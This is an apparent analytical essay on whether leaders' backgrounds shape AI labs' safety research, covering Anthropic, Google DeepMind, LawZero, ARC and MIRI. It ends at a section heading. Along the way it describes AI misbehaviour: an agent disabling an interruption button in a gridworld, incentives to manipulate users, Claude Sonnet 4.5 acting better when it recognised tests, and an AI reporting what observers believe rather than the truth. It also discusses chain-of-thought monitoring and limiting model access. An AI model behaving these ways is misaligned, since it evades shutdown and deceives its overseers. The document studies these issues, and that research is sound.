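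## Do founders' specialties explain the bets of Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

OpenAI may have chosen Pachocki because of plans it already had. That explanation is weaker for founders, because no existing lab chose them. A leader's background should therefore be most likely to shape safety research at a company the leader started. But at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the safety approaches most closely match the backgrounds of specialists who worked with the founders.

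### Anthropic's physicists

Several of Anthropic's founders trained as physicists. Jared Kaplan was a professor of theoretical physics at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish has a doctorate in the same field from Stanford. Dario Amodei's doctoral thesis at Princeton, *Network-Scale Electrophysiology* (2011), was about recording many nerve cells at once and describing their collective behaviour.

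At OpenAI, all three worked on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained language models of many sizes and measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model is at predicting the next piece of text. As long as a model had enough data and training, they found that:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Making a model ten times larger reduces its loss by about 16%, since 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84. Developers could therefore use small models to forecast how well a much larger one would do.

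In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," Kaplan and colleagues worked the way physicists do, ignoring most details of the networks and looking for a simple law connecting a few quantities over a very wide range. Someone who knew only this paper might have predicted that Anthropic would test safety methods on models of several sizes and prefer methods that improve as models grow, but would have had little reason to predict which methods it would choose.

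### Constitutional AI

Kaplan was also the senior author of *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced one of Anthropic's best-known training methods. The method starts with a model that has been trained with RLHF to be helpful but will still answer harmful requests. If the model explains how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the researchers show it a written principle, such as one against helping with illegal acts, and ask it to criticise and rewrite its answer. They do this for many requests and principles, then train the model on the rewritten answers.

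In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The rest works like ordinary RLHF, using the AI's choices to teach harmlessness and people's choices to teach helpfulness. People write the principles but no longer have to label individual answers as harmful or harmless.

This fits Amodei's earlier work well. He co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind his reputation as a co-inventor of RLHF. But its six co-authors also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, later of OpenAI. Because the paper is part of the background of leaders at all three labs, it can't explain why one lab's safety research differs from the others'.

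An observer who knew nothing about Anthropic's founders would also have guessed that the lab would do research like Constitutional AI. Delaney and colleagues classify Constitutional AI under human feedback, the largest category of safety papers in their count.

The physicists' influence is easier to see in how Bai and colleagues tested the method. They gave models of different sizes 438 pairs of answers and checked how often each picked the better one. Larger models did better, and reasoning step by step helped them further. The researchers took this as a sign that AI judges could increasingly replace human ones as models improved. Yuntao Bai, the first author, had also published theoretical physics before joining Anthropic. But controlling an AI with a list of written principles sounds more like a lawyer's or philosopher's idea than a physicist's.

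### Does physics lead to interpretability?

Physics and interpretability match most closely in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei co-authored. The researchers wanted to know why so many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. They suspected superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

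To test this, they built networks small enough to work out exactly how they worked. One had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when each was rare, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The stored features overlapped, but this did little harm because two of them seldom appeared together. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network could switch abruptly from one arrangement to another, which they compared to a phase change such as water freezing.

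Studying a simplified system with a known answer and mapping its phases is typical of physics, but the physicists were helping to develop a theory for a question that interpretability researchers were already asking. According to Amodei, the idea of superposition goes back to mathematical work on compressed sensing, and researchers studying vision models had already proposed it to explain why some neurons were hard to interpret.

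Chris Olah, one of those researchers, had worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. He has no degree in physics or any other subject. Amodei considers him unusual for having seriously tried to understand everything inside a network, not just why it behaved in a particular way. Anthropic's interpretability programme would have been far easier to predict from Olah's earlier papers than from Kaplan's or McCandlish's.

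Amodei's thesis is a better predictor than theirs. He spent years recording nerve cells, and his essay on interpretability is full of comparisons with the brain. He likens some artificial neurons to the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, a human brain cell that seemed to respond to one particular celebrity. He also says that artificially strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude was almost like zapping part of someone's brain. The change made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

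However, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and became its chief executive, also has a doctorate in neuroscience, and DeepMind's best-known early safety papers were about the goals and incentives of AI agents. Two founders are too few to settle the question, but training in neuroscience evidently doesn't always lead to a bet on interpretability. In 2025, Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had made him increasingly focused on interpretability over the previous few months. His thesis was 14 years old by then, so it can't explain the timing.

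Recruiting a specialist doesn't fully explain a lab's bet either. OpenAI employed Olah and the physicists at the same time but didn't give interpretability the prominence it later had at Anthropic. Amodei says Anthropic's founders decided together to make it central. This suggests that a leader's priorities can matter a great deal even when they come from a colleague's specialty.

Amodei's main argument for interpretability doesn't depend on physics or neuroscience. He compares RLHF and Constitutional AI to the material a student studies, and interpretability to the exam. If developers train a model to look good on interpretability tests, they lose their independent check, so he recommends great caution. Pachocki gives nearly the same reason for leaving a model's written reasoning alone. Both apply the standard machine learning rule against training on the test data, but they use it to defend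 different methods.

### Anthropic's more recent work

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei again recommended both approaches, discussing training with a constitution first and interpretability second. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), Kahn thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

Olah's influence also remained visible. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers inserted a concept's activity pattern into a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The acknowledgements credit Olah with significant help in framing the paper. Tom Henighan, a co-author of the scaling-laws paper, supported the experiments' infrastructure.

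Some of Anthropic's most useful interpretability work has needed very little theory. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's internal activity during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

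The method was simpler than you would expect from the founders' background in physics or from Olah's plan to understand a whole network. The researchers still had only a rough idea of how the model recognised a test.

### Shane Legg and the theory of intelligent agents

Legg came to AI safety from theory. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Marcus Hutter, who had designed an ideal but impossible-to-build agent called AIXI. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a sum over every environment a computer could simulate:

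intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × score

For each environment, K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and the agent's score is the reward it can expect there. Each score is multiplied by 2^-K, so simpler environments count for more, and the results are added up. Suppose there were only two environments, with K equal to 2 and 3, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that scores 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other gets 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. An agent with the opposite scores gets 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment.

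DeepMind's early safety team included Leike and Tom Everitt, both former doctoral students of Hutter, and Laurent Orseau, who had published with him. All three worked with Legg on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of eight small environments in which an agent moves around a grid. In each one, the agent sees a reward, but the researchers also keep a hidden score for whether it behaves safely.

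In one world, the agent must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped, as if a supervisor had switched it off. It can first press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, which gives an ordinary learning agent an incentive to do it, but the hidden score counts this as unsafe. Other worlds test whether an agent causes needless damage or behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. The two standard learning agents the researchers tried did not solve the problems satisfactorily.

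Everitt and colleagues also developed a way to find such incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. Suppose a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its choice of posts can change a user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to manipulate those opinions. If designers instead reward it for the clicks they would predict from the user's original opinions, changing those opinions no longer earns it anything, so even a very capable system has no incentive to do so.

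This early work resembles Legg's thesis much more than Anthropic's interpretability research resembles its founders' physics. All of it concerns what a general agent would do if it pursued its reward effectively, regardless of how the agent worked internally. But few people held doctorates on the safety of general agents when DeepMind was building its team, and Hutter had trained several of them, so a leader from another field might have hired the same people. Legg was also working on human feedback in 2017, so his interests were already broader than his thesis.

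By 2024 the theory had become a smaller part of the agenda. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists the team's three "big bets" over the previous year and a half: amplified oversight (the team's term for scalable oversight), mechanistic interpretability, and "frontier safety", which includes testing models for dangerous abilities. Legg was the team's executive sponsor, but a reader of his thesis would not have predicted any of these bets.

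Outside the three bets, the team continued its theoretical work on causal incentives and later proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world. This work is close to the questions in Legg's thesis. It is the kind of modest, lasting effect that the weak claim predicts, though Everitt's presence may explain it just as well as Legg's.

Legg's specialty is more visible in what he talks about. In September 2026, he disagreed with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had declared that the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Legg doubted that OpenAI's latest model met even OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times interview. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Legg wrote his thesis on defining machine intelligence, so he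 might well care about what counts as AGI, but that interest doesn't tell us which safety methods his company funds.

### Anca Dragan's robots

Anca Dragan became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in early 2024, while on leave from the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Anca Dragan*, a biography from her time at Berkeley, her doctorate was on "legible" motion planning for robots, and she then worked on how robots can learn what people want them to do.

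A robot moves legibly if someone watching can quickly tell what it is trying to do. If it reaches straight towards one of two cups close together, an observer may not know which cup it is reaching for until the last moment. Swinging its arm out to one side is less efficient but makes the goal obvious sooner.

Dragan also studied the reverse problem, in which the robot has to infer a person's goals. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), she and colleagues considered a designer who tells a robot how to value grass and dirt paths but forgets that it might meet lava. An ordinary robot would treat its instructions as complete and might cross the lava. Theirs treats the instructions as evidence of what the designer wants. Because the designer wrote them for terrain without lava, they don't show whether lava is acceptable, so a cautious robot goes around it.

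A lab that followed this background closely would concentrate on learning human preferences and being cautious when they are unclear. The background of Dragan's colleague Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, strengthens this prediction. Dragan was one of his doctoral advisers at Berkeley, where he wrote his thesis on inferring preferences from the state of the world. For example, a robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room can infer that people have taken care not to knock it over.

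In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025), Dragan, Shah and colleagues announced a long technical safety plan with two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to train models well, partly through amplified oversight. The second is to limit the harm a model could do if that training failed, by monitoring it and restricting its access. Amplified oversight is related to Dragan's work, since both are about giving an AI the right goals when people can't fully specify them. But amplified oversight had been one of the team's big bets for about a year before she took over.

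Monitoring and restricting a model that may already have bad goals is much further from Dragan's specialty. By then, her view of how soon general AI could arrive had also changed. In her Future of Life Institute profile, *Anca Dragan*, she was highly sceptical that progress in AI could soon lead to general AI. In the 2025 announcement, she and Legg warned that AGI "could be here within the coming years".

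Chain-of-thought monitoring then became more prominent. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, listed their work on it first among the team's highlights. They said monitoring had become a priority about two years earlier because it seemed likely that developers would soon need it. Dragan and Legg both co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In September 2026, Dragan and Shah also wrote an essay for the DeepMind Institute, a new research institute that Legg helps lead, urging developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

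Dragan's goal of making AI's reasoning legible has less in common with her thesis work on legible robots than the shared word suggests, because the methods are nearly opposite. A legible robot adjusts its movements so that an observer can read its intentions, whereas developers worry that training a model to adjust its reasoning for an observer would make that reasoning less honest.

Google DeepMind's team also changed its mind about working on current products. It used to avoid most safety problems in Gemini, the company's main AI model, because it thought they were a poor guide to future risks. By 2026 it was working closely with the Gemini teams because it thought current models had become similar enough to those that might soon speed up AI research. Dragan, Shah and Legg were there before and after the change, so their backgrounds can't explain it.

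Shah thinks such reversals are normal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that some researchers once wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so that the models could help with alignment research. Many would now remove that writing because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or help it evade safeguards. Shah used this example to argue against binding commitments, but such reversals also make it harder to predict safety research from a leader's past. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he says his team often plans only three months to five years ahead.

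### Why Neel Nanda's team cut back sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda's background should have made him favor sparse autoencoders, interpretability's most popular technique. He worked at Anthropic under Olah, according to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, before leading Google DeepMind's interpretability team. That team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had used to find millions of features in Claude. It designed two improved versions and released a large, free collection of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers.

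The team measured its progress by how accurately the features could reconstruct a network's activity using only a few at a time. Those measurements improved, but it was unclear how much the improvement mattered. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. The team therefore chose a practical task and compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools.

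The task was to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who published the results in March 2025, used about 4,000 examples for training and a similar number for the hardest test. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in them. The hardest test used different prompt sources and disguises from the training examples, to check whether a detector had learned to recognise harmful intent or just particular phrases.

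The simpler tool was a linear probe, which classifies the request by a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. The other detectors could use only a few of the features that a sparse autoencoder had found. The researchers expected these to do better on unfamiliar examples, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

They found the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 even on the hardest test. A score of 1 means that it always ranks a harmful request above a harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples well. One using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

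Another experiment helped explain the failure. The researchers trained a linear probe on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity. This lowered the probe's score by less than 0.001 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was losing some of the information the probe needed. That loss doesn't fully explain the failure, since harmful intent may also be too vague an idea to build from a handful of features.

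The sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have relied on question marks instead of harmful content. Smith and colleagues corrected this and similar differences, which probably helped the linear probe too. They admit that this made the comparison slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders.

Nanda's team considered the results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify changing direction. Other teams had also reported that sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods at detecting concepts, steering models and removing knowledge, though Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for them in detecting misuse of biology. The dispute continued, and the Stanford web page *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper whose title states that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple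 methods at steering. Still, Nanda's team decided that the technique was unlikely to transform interpretability and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team still works on sparse autoencoders. Nanda still rates them highly for suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, and in December 2025 the team released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of interpretability tools that includes them. But linear probes now help protect Gemini from misuse.

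This counts against the strong claim. You could have predicted the team's main method in 2024 from Nanda's background, but not a year later, when he was still in charge. Olah and Nanda also had much the same specialty, yet Nanda came to doubt that anyone could fully reverse-engineer a large network while Anthropic's chief executive was still aiming for something like a complete brain scan of a model. But Nanda led only one team and didn't control how much Google DeepMind spent on interpretability compared with other approaches.

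The weak claim has more support, because Nanda's team kept working in areas close to its expertise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose important problems that suit their existing skills, such as working with a network's internals or investigating why a model behaved strangely. A team that follows this advice will be influenced by its background when it chooses research, even if it isn't attached to a particular method.

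Disappointing evidence also doesn't always lead the lab to change course. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported poor results for debates between two AIs in front of a weaker judge. On tasks where the debaters had no extra information, judges who saw a debate did no better than judges who didn't. Shah and colleagues blamed the judges and planned to improve them, and two years later debate still took up most of the oversight team's effort. They could have defended sparse autoencoders similarly, by blaming how the autoencoders were trained instead of the idea. Deciding which failures are worth trying to fix takes judgment, and a leader's background may influence that decision more than it influences a simple comparison of results.

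## What do labs built around one scientist's idea show?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many specialists, so it is hard to attribute their safety research to any one person's background. A few other organisations began with one scientist's idea, and their research tends to resemble the founder's earlier work very closely. However, this is the weakest evidence that a leader's background changes a lab's priorities, because each of these labs started with the founder's research plan and had no earlier priorities to change.

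LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, is the clearest example. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. LawZero says in its job advertisements that its scientific direction is based on his research and methods.

### Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training gives AI goals that nobody chose. Training on human text teaches a model to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning rewards it for getting results. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that could account for the data, and another would combine those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

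To avoid imitating people, Scientist AI would separate what they claim from what is true. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such things. Scientist AI's data would record that a particular author wrote the sentence on a particular date. The author may have written it because it is true, but could also be lying or mistaken, so the system would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

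The 2026 version of the design has a "Predictor", which estimates probabilities, and an "Explainer", which suggests explanations for it to consider. Imagine that an AI agent wants to delete a folder, and someone asks the Predictor whether this would destroy a customer's data. The Explainer suggests that the folder is either a spare copy or the only copy. The Predictor thinks these are 80% and 20% likely, and puts the chance of losing the data at 1% for a spare copy and 90% for the only copy. Then:

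P(loss) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.188

If the Predictor had output 5% for the direct question, its answers would be inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency. A guardrail built on the Predictor could block the deletion, since a 19% chance of losing the data is probably too high.

Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to predict bank failures so confidently that it caused them. The Predictor would learn from a fixed set of data. LawZero could add the results of the Predictor's forecasts to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

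This fits Bengio's earlier research well. He and his colleagues suggested building on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method he had helped develop a few years earlier. Reinforcement learning usually trains a system to choose the option with the highest score. A GFlowNet learns to choose options in proportion to their scores, so if two explanations score 3 and 1, it picks them 75% and 25% of the time. It therefore still considers the less likely explanation, which matters for safety when that explanation is that the folder is the only copy.

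Bengio's expertise in probability plausibly explains which solution he chose once he was worried about AI, but his background doesn't explain why he turned to safety. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said he had known the arguments about losing control of AI for more than a decade, partly through a student, David Krueger. He hadn't paid much attention to them because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about that work. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out, largely out of concern for his children.

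### Would Scientist AI be safe and useful?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to prove that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Their main result is:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, you would group all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective, then take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

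They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, which a randomly chosen Predictor would almost never give. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful outcomes. But they haven't measured either number for a real system, so the proof is only as convincing as these arguments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

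Sceptics worry that a goal could develop inside the network even though nobody rewarded it, perhaps because planning helps with prediction. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either appear in the Explainer's written explanations, where people could find it, or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. They admit that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

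Another objection is that a system that only observes can't reliably tell causes from coincidences. A scientist who suspects that a drug works tests this by giving it to some patients and not others. Bengio answers that the system could recommend experiments for people to run, and the results could become part of its data. This would probably be slower than letting an AI run experiments itself.

Companies also want AI that can act, not just make predictions. LawZero first proposed using the Predictor to check the actions of other companies' agents. In the Wiblin interview, Bengio said the Predictor could itself become an agent. A program would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then choose an action based on those estimates. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover such agents. LawZero had added a major new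 aim within a year of its launch, in response to demand for AI that acts rather than anything new in its founder's background.

Ordinary models may also be acquiring some of the consistency that LawZero wants. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short sets of records, such as how often a source had been right before. He asked each model separately for the probability of a claim, of each possible explanation, and of the claim under each explanation. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the probability it gave for the claim differed from the one implied by its other answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was 1.9 points. Some other models did much worse, especially when the claim depended on several linked facts.

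If standard training keeps improving consistency, LawZero's method will have less to add. But a consistent model can still be wrong. On Potash's scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from its own implied answers. His test also couldn't detect hidden goals, which Bengio most wants to prevent.

By late 2026 LawZero had produced mostly theory. Besides the two papers on its design, it had published Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues' *The Scientist AI* (2026), an overview without the mathematics. LawZero also lists an experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models at one sentence of a text. The models could often identify the sentence, and the researchers wondered whether models might use such signals to notice that they were being trained. The experiment is closer to Anthropic's work on introspection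 than to Scientist AI, so even a lab with one central idea does some research outside it.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) has announced up to C$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments. Bengio thinks training a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions, and critics doubt it can be built in time to matter. Bengio replied to Wiblin that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches.

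### Yann LeCun's built-in guardrails

LeCun shares much of Bengio's background but proposes a very different kind of safe AI. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) advised researchers to "abandon probabilistic models", the basis of Bengio's design. To predict which of these plans a lab would follow, you would need to know which methods its founder had worked on within deep learning, not just that the founder was a pioneer of the field.

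LeCun's system would plan using a world model, which predicts how an action would change the system's surroundings. It would score each plan with two cost functions. The task cost measures how far the plan would leave the system from its goal. The guardrail cost, which the system can't alter, rises if any step of the plan would be unsafe. The system would search for the plan with the lowest total cost before acting.

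For example, a kitchen robot built to LeCun's design might have two routes for carrying a knife. The direct route goes straight past a child and has a task cost of 10 and a guardrail cost of 100. The longer route has a task cost of 15 and no guardrail cost, so the robot would take it because its total cost is 15 rather than 110. RLHF is meant to train a model in advance to behave well, but an unusual prompt may still bypass that training. LeCun's robot would instead check every new plan against the guardrails.

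The planning comes from model predictive control, an established engineering method in which a controller simulates several possible next steps and picks the best. The world model draws on LeCun's own research. In LeCun and Manyika's interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun recalled working on video prediction for at least ten years before researchers had much success predicting text. A model can give a probability to every possible next word, but not to every possible next video frame, because there are far too many. LeCun therefore wants models to ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf, and predict a simplified description of the scene.

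He also prefers energy-based models, which give a low number, called an energy, to things that fit together and a higher number to things that don't. A ball falling off a table would get a low energy, and a ball floating beside it would get a high one. Unlike probabilities, the energies don't have to add up to 1, which gives designers more freedom.

Part of LeCun's case against language models is a calculation of how errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each word-like piece of text has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 100, that is about 37%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Reasoning models can notice an error and go back to correct it, so the formula doesn't describe them well.

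Defining the guardrails is a problem in itself. *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a 2023 critique, argues that the design might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem with the system's built-in costs. A rule against hurting people, for instance, needs a way to recognise hurt in the world model's predictions. If it relied on detecting cries of pain, a plan that silenced the victim would pass. The guardrails also can't stop a harm that the world model fails to predict.

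LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails gradually, as they made jet engines reliable, and doesn't think intelligence by itself creates a desire to dominate. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to the critique, suggests design changes that might solve the problem. Gradual improvement seems reasonable for a kitchen robot, but it is riskier for a system so capable that its first serious mistake could be irreversible.

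### Why Meta didn't follow its chief AI scientist

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, but little of the company's safety work appears to draw on his proposal. Meta trained its Llama 2 language model with RLHF, and its best-known safety tools, such as Llama Guard, are filters and tests for language models. LeCun's colleagues in Meta's fundamental research group did build world models, and in 2025 they used one, V-JEPA 2, to plan a robot arm's movements, but this was mainly research on making AI more capable.

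In his 2024 slides, LeCun advertised Llama 2 and then declared that models of its kind "are doomed", which shows how far apart he and Meta were. Other managers ran the Llama project, and in 2025 Meta created a new superintelligence lab with a different chief scientist. Judged by titles, Meta is a strong counterexample to the idea that a chief scientist's background predicts a lab's main safety approach. But LeCun had little control over the products that most needed safety work, so he may not have been the relevant leader.

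LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Smith (2025) reported that his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it launched. The company later raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, according to WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*. LeCun is the company's executive chairman.

LeCun's ideas and his lab's research now match closely, but investors were paying for those ideas. In *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), AMI Labs says its main goal is to build systems that understand the real world. Serena, an investor, adds on its *AMI Labs* page that the systems will plan under constraints "with an emphasis on safety and reliability". In LeCun's design, the same planner makes the system both capable and safe, so you could count nearly all of the company's work as safety research or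 almost none of it.

### Paul Christiano and explanations a computer could check

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. His doctorate was in theoretical computer science, where he studied algorithms and ways to learn from recommendations when some recommenders are dishonest. But he was also the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that Amodei, Legg and Leike co-wrote, and had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, so an observer in 2021 might well have expected ARC to work on RLHF.

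ARC concentrated on theory instead. Its first report, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know what happened, but if people trained it on their own judgments, it may have learned to report what someone watching the camera would believe. That answer matches the true one in every case people can check. Bengio tries to address this problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge," by separating claims from facts.

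ARC then looked for a way to explain a network's behaviour that would be more rigorous than testing but easier than a mathematical proof. In 2022, Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman proposed assuming that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 1,000. The starting estimate is that both are on for one input in a million. At that rate, ordinary testing would take about a million inputs to find one such failure. If someone discovers that the same phrase triggers both signals, the estimate goes up.

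This looks like the work of a theoretical computer scientist, so Christiano's original field was a better guide to it than his more recent work on RLHF. At OpenAI, by contrast, Pachocki's recent project on reasoning models was a better guide to his safety bet than his doctorate was.

An obvious objection to ARC's plan is that an explanation of a huge network might be as complicated as the network itself, and missing one connection could make a danger seem far less likely than it is. ARC hopes a computer could find the explanation during training, so no person would have to understand it. Early results were mixed. In 2024, ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small language models give very rare outputs. Searching for inputs that cause the output worked better than extrapolating from the numbers the network produces, and both worked better than random testing.

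ARC also did work that had little to do with theory and that Christiano's background would not have led you to expect. One of its teams, led by Beth Barnes, tested whether models such as GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. That team became the independent evaluator METR in 2023.

### Safe Superintelligence's missing papers

Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would develop safety and capability together. Investors had put in about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, although the company had published no research showing how it planned to meet these goals.

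In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models generalise much worse than people do, and suggested building AI that cares about all sentient life. His interest in generalisation fits his work at OpenAI. But without papers or staffing figures, outsiders can't check what his company is working on. Any match between his background and the company's priorities would therefore be based on his own description of his plans.

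### The institute that changed its mind

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more informative than these labs because it is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, co-founded it in 2000 under another name. Nate Soares, a former software engineer, became its executive director in 2015. For years its researchers used logic and decision theory to study how an ideal AI should reason. Yudkowsky developed many of these ideas at the institute, so they weren't part of the background he brought to it.

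One of MIRI's questions was how an AI should choose when another copy of it faces the same decision. Suppose each copy can cooperate or betray the other, and each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. If both follow standard reasoning, they betray each other and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that the AI should choose as if it were deciding for both copies, since two identical programs will give the same answer, and it would therefore cooperate.

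MIRI's researchers also studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Before calculating a distant digit of pi, for example, you might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being 7. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a method that treats such probabilities like market prices. It adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

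Many machine-learning researchers objected that real AI systems look nothing like these ideal reasoners. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could aim a rocket at the moon without first understanding gravity, even though the theory of gravity doesn't explain how to build an engine. The comparison works only if intelligence has laws as simple as those of gravity, which is still uncertain.

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that a newer research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence. They were still MIRI's leading thinkers, and Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in 2023, had been one of its managers for years.

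The leaders' backgrounds stayed the same while the agenda changed, so their backgrounds can't explain the timing of the change. MIRI's explanation is that its technical research was going too slowly and AI was advancing too fast. Background may still have affected how its leaders reacted. Someone who had never expected a complete theory of safe AI might have responded to the lack of one by testing language models instead of trying to stop everybody else. But nobody in 2016 could have predicted from Yudkowsky's and Soares's knowledge of decision theory that they would be promoting a book in 2025.

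## Does a line of research follow the person who leaves?

MIRI's research changed while the same people led it. We can also look at what happens when a research leader changes employers. If leaders matter, their line of research should weaken at the lab they leave and grow at the one they join. Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Chris Olah all led safety research at OpenAI and have moved often enough to check this.

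### How debate could help a weak judge

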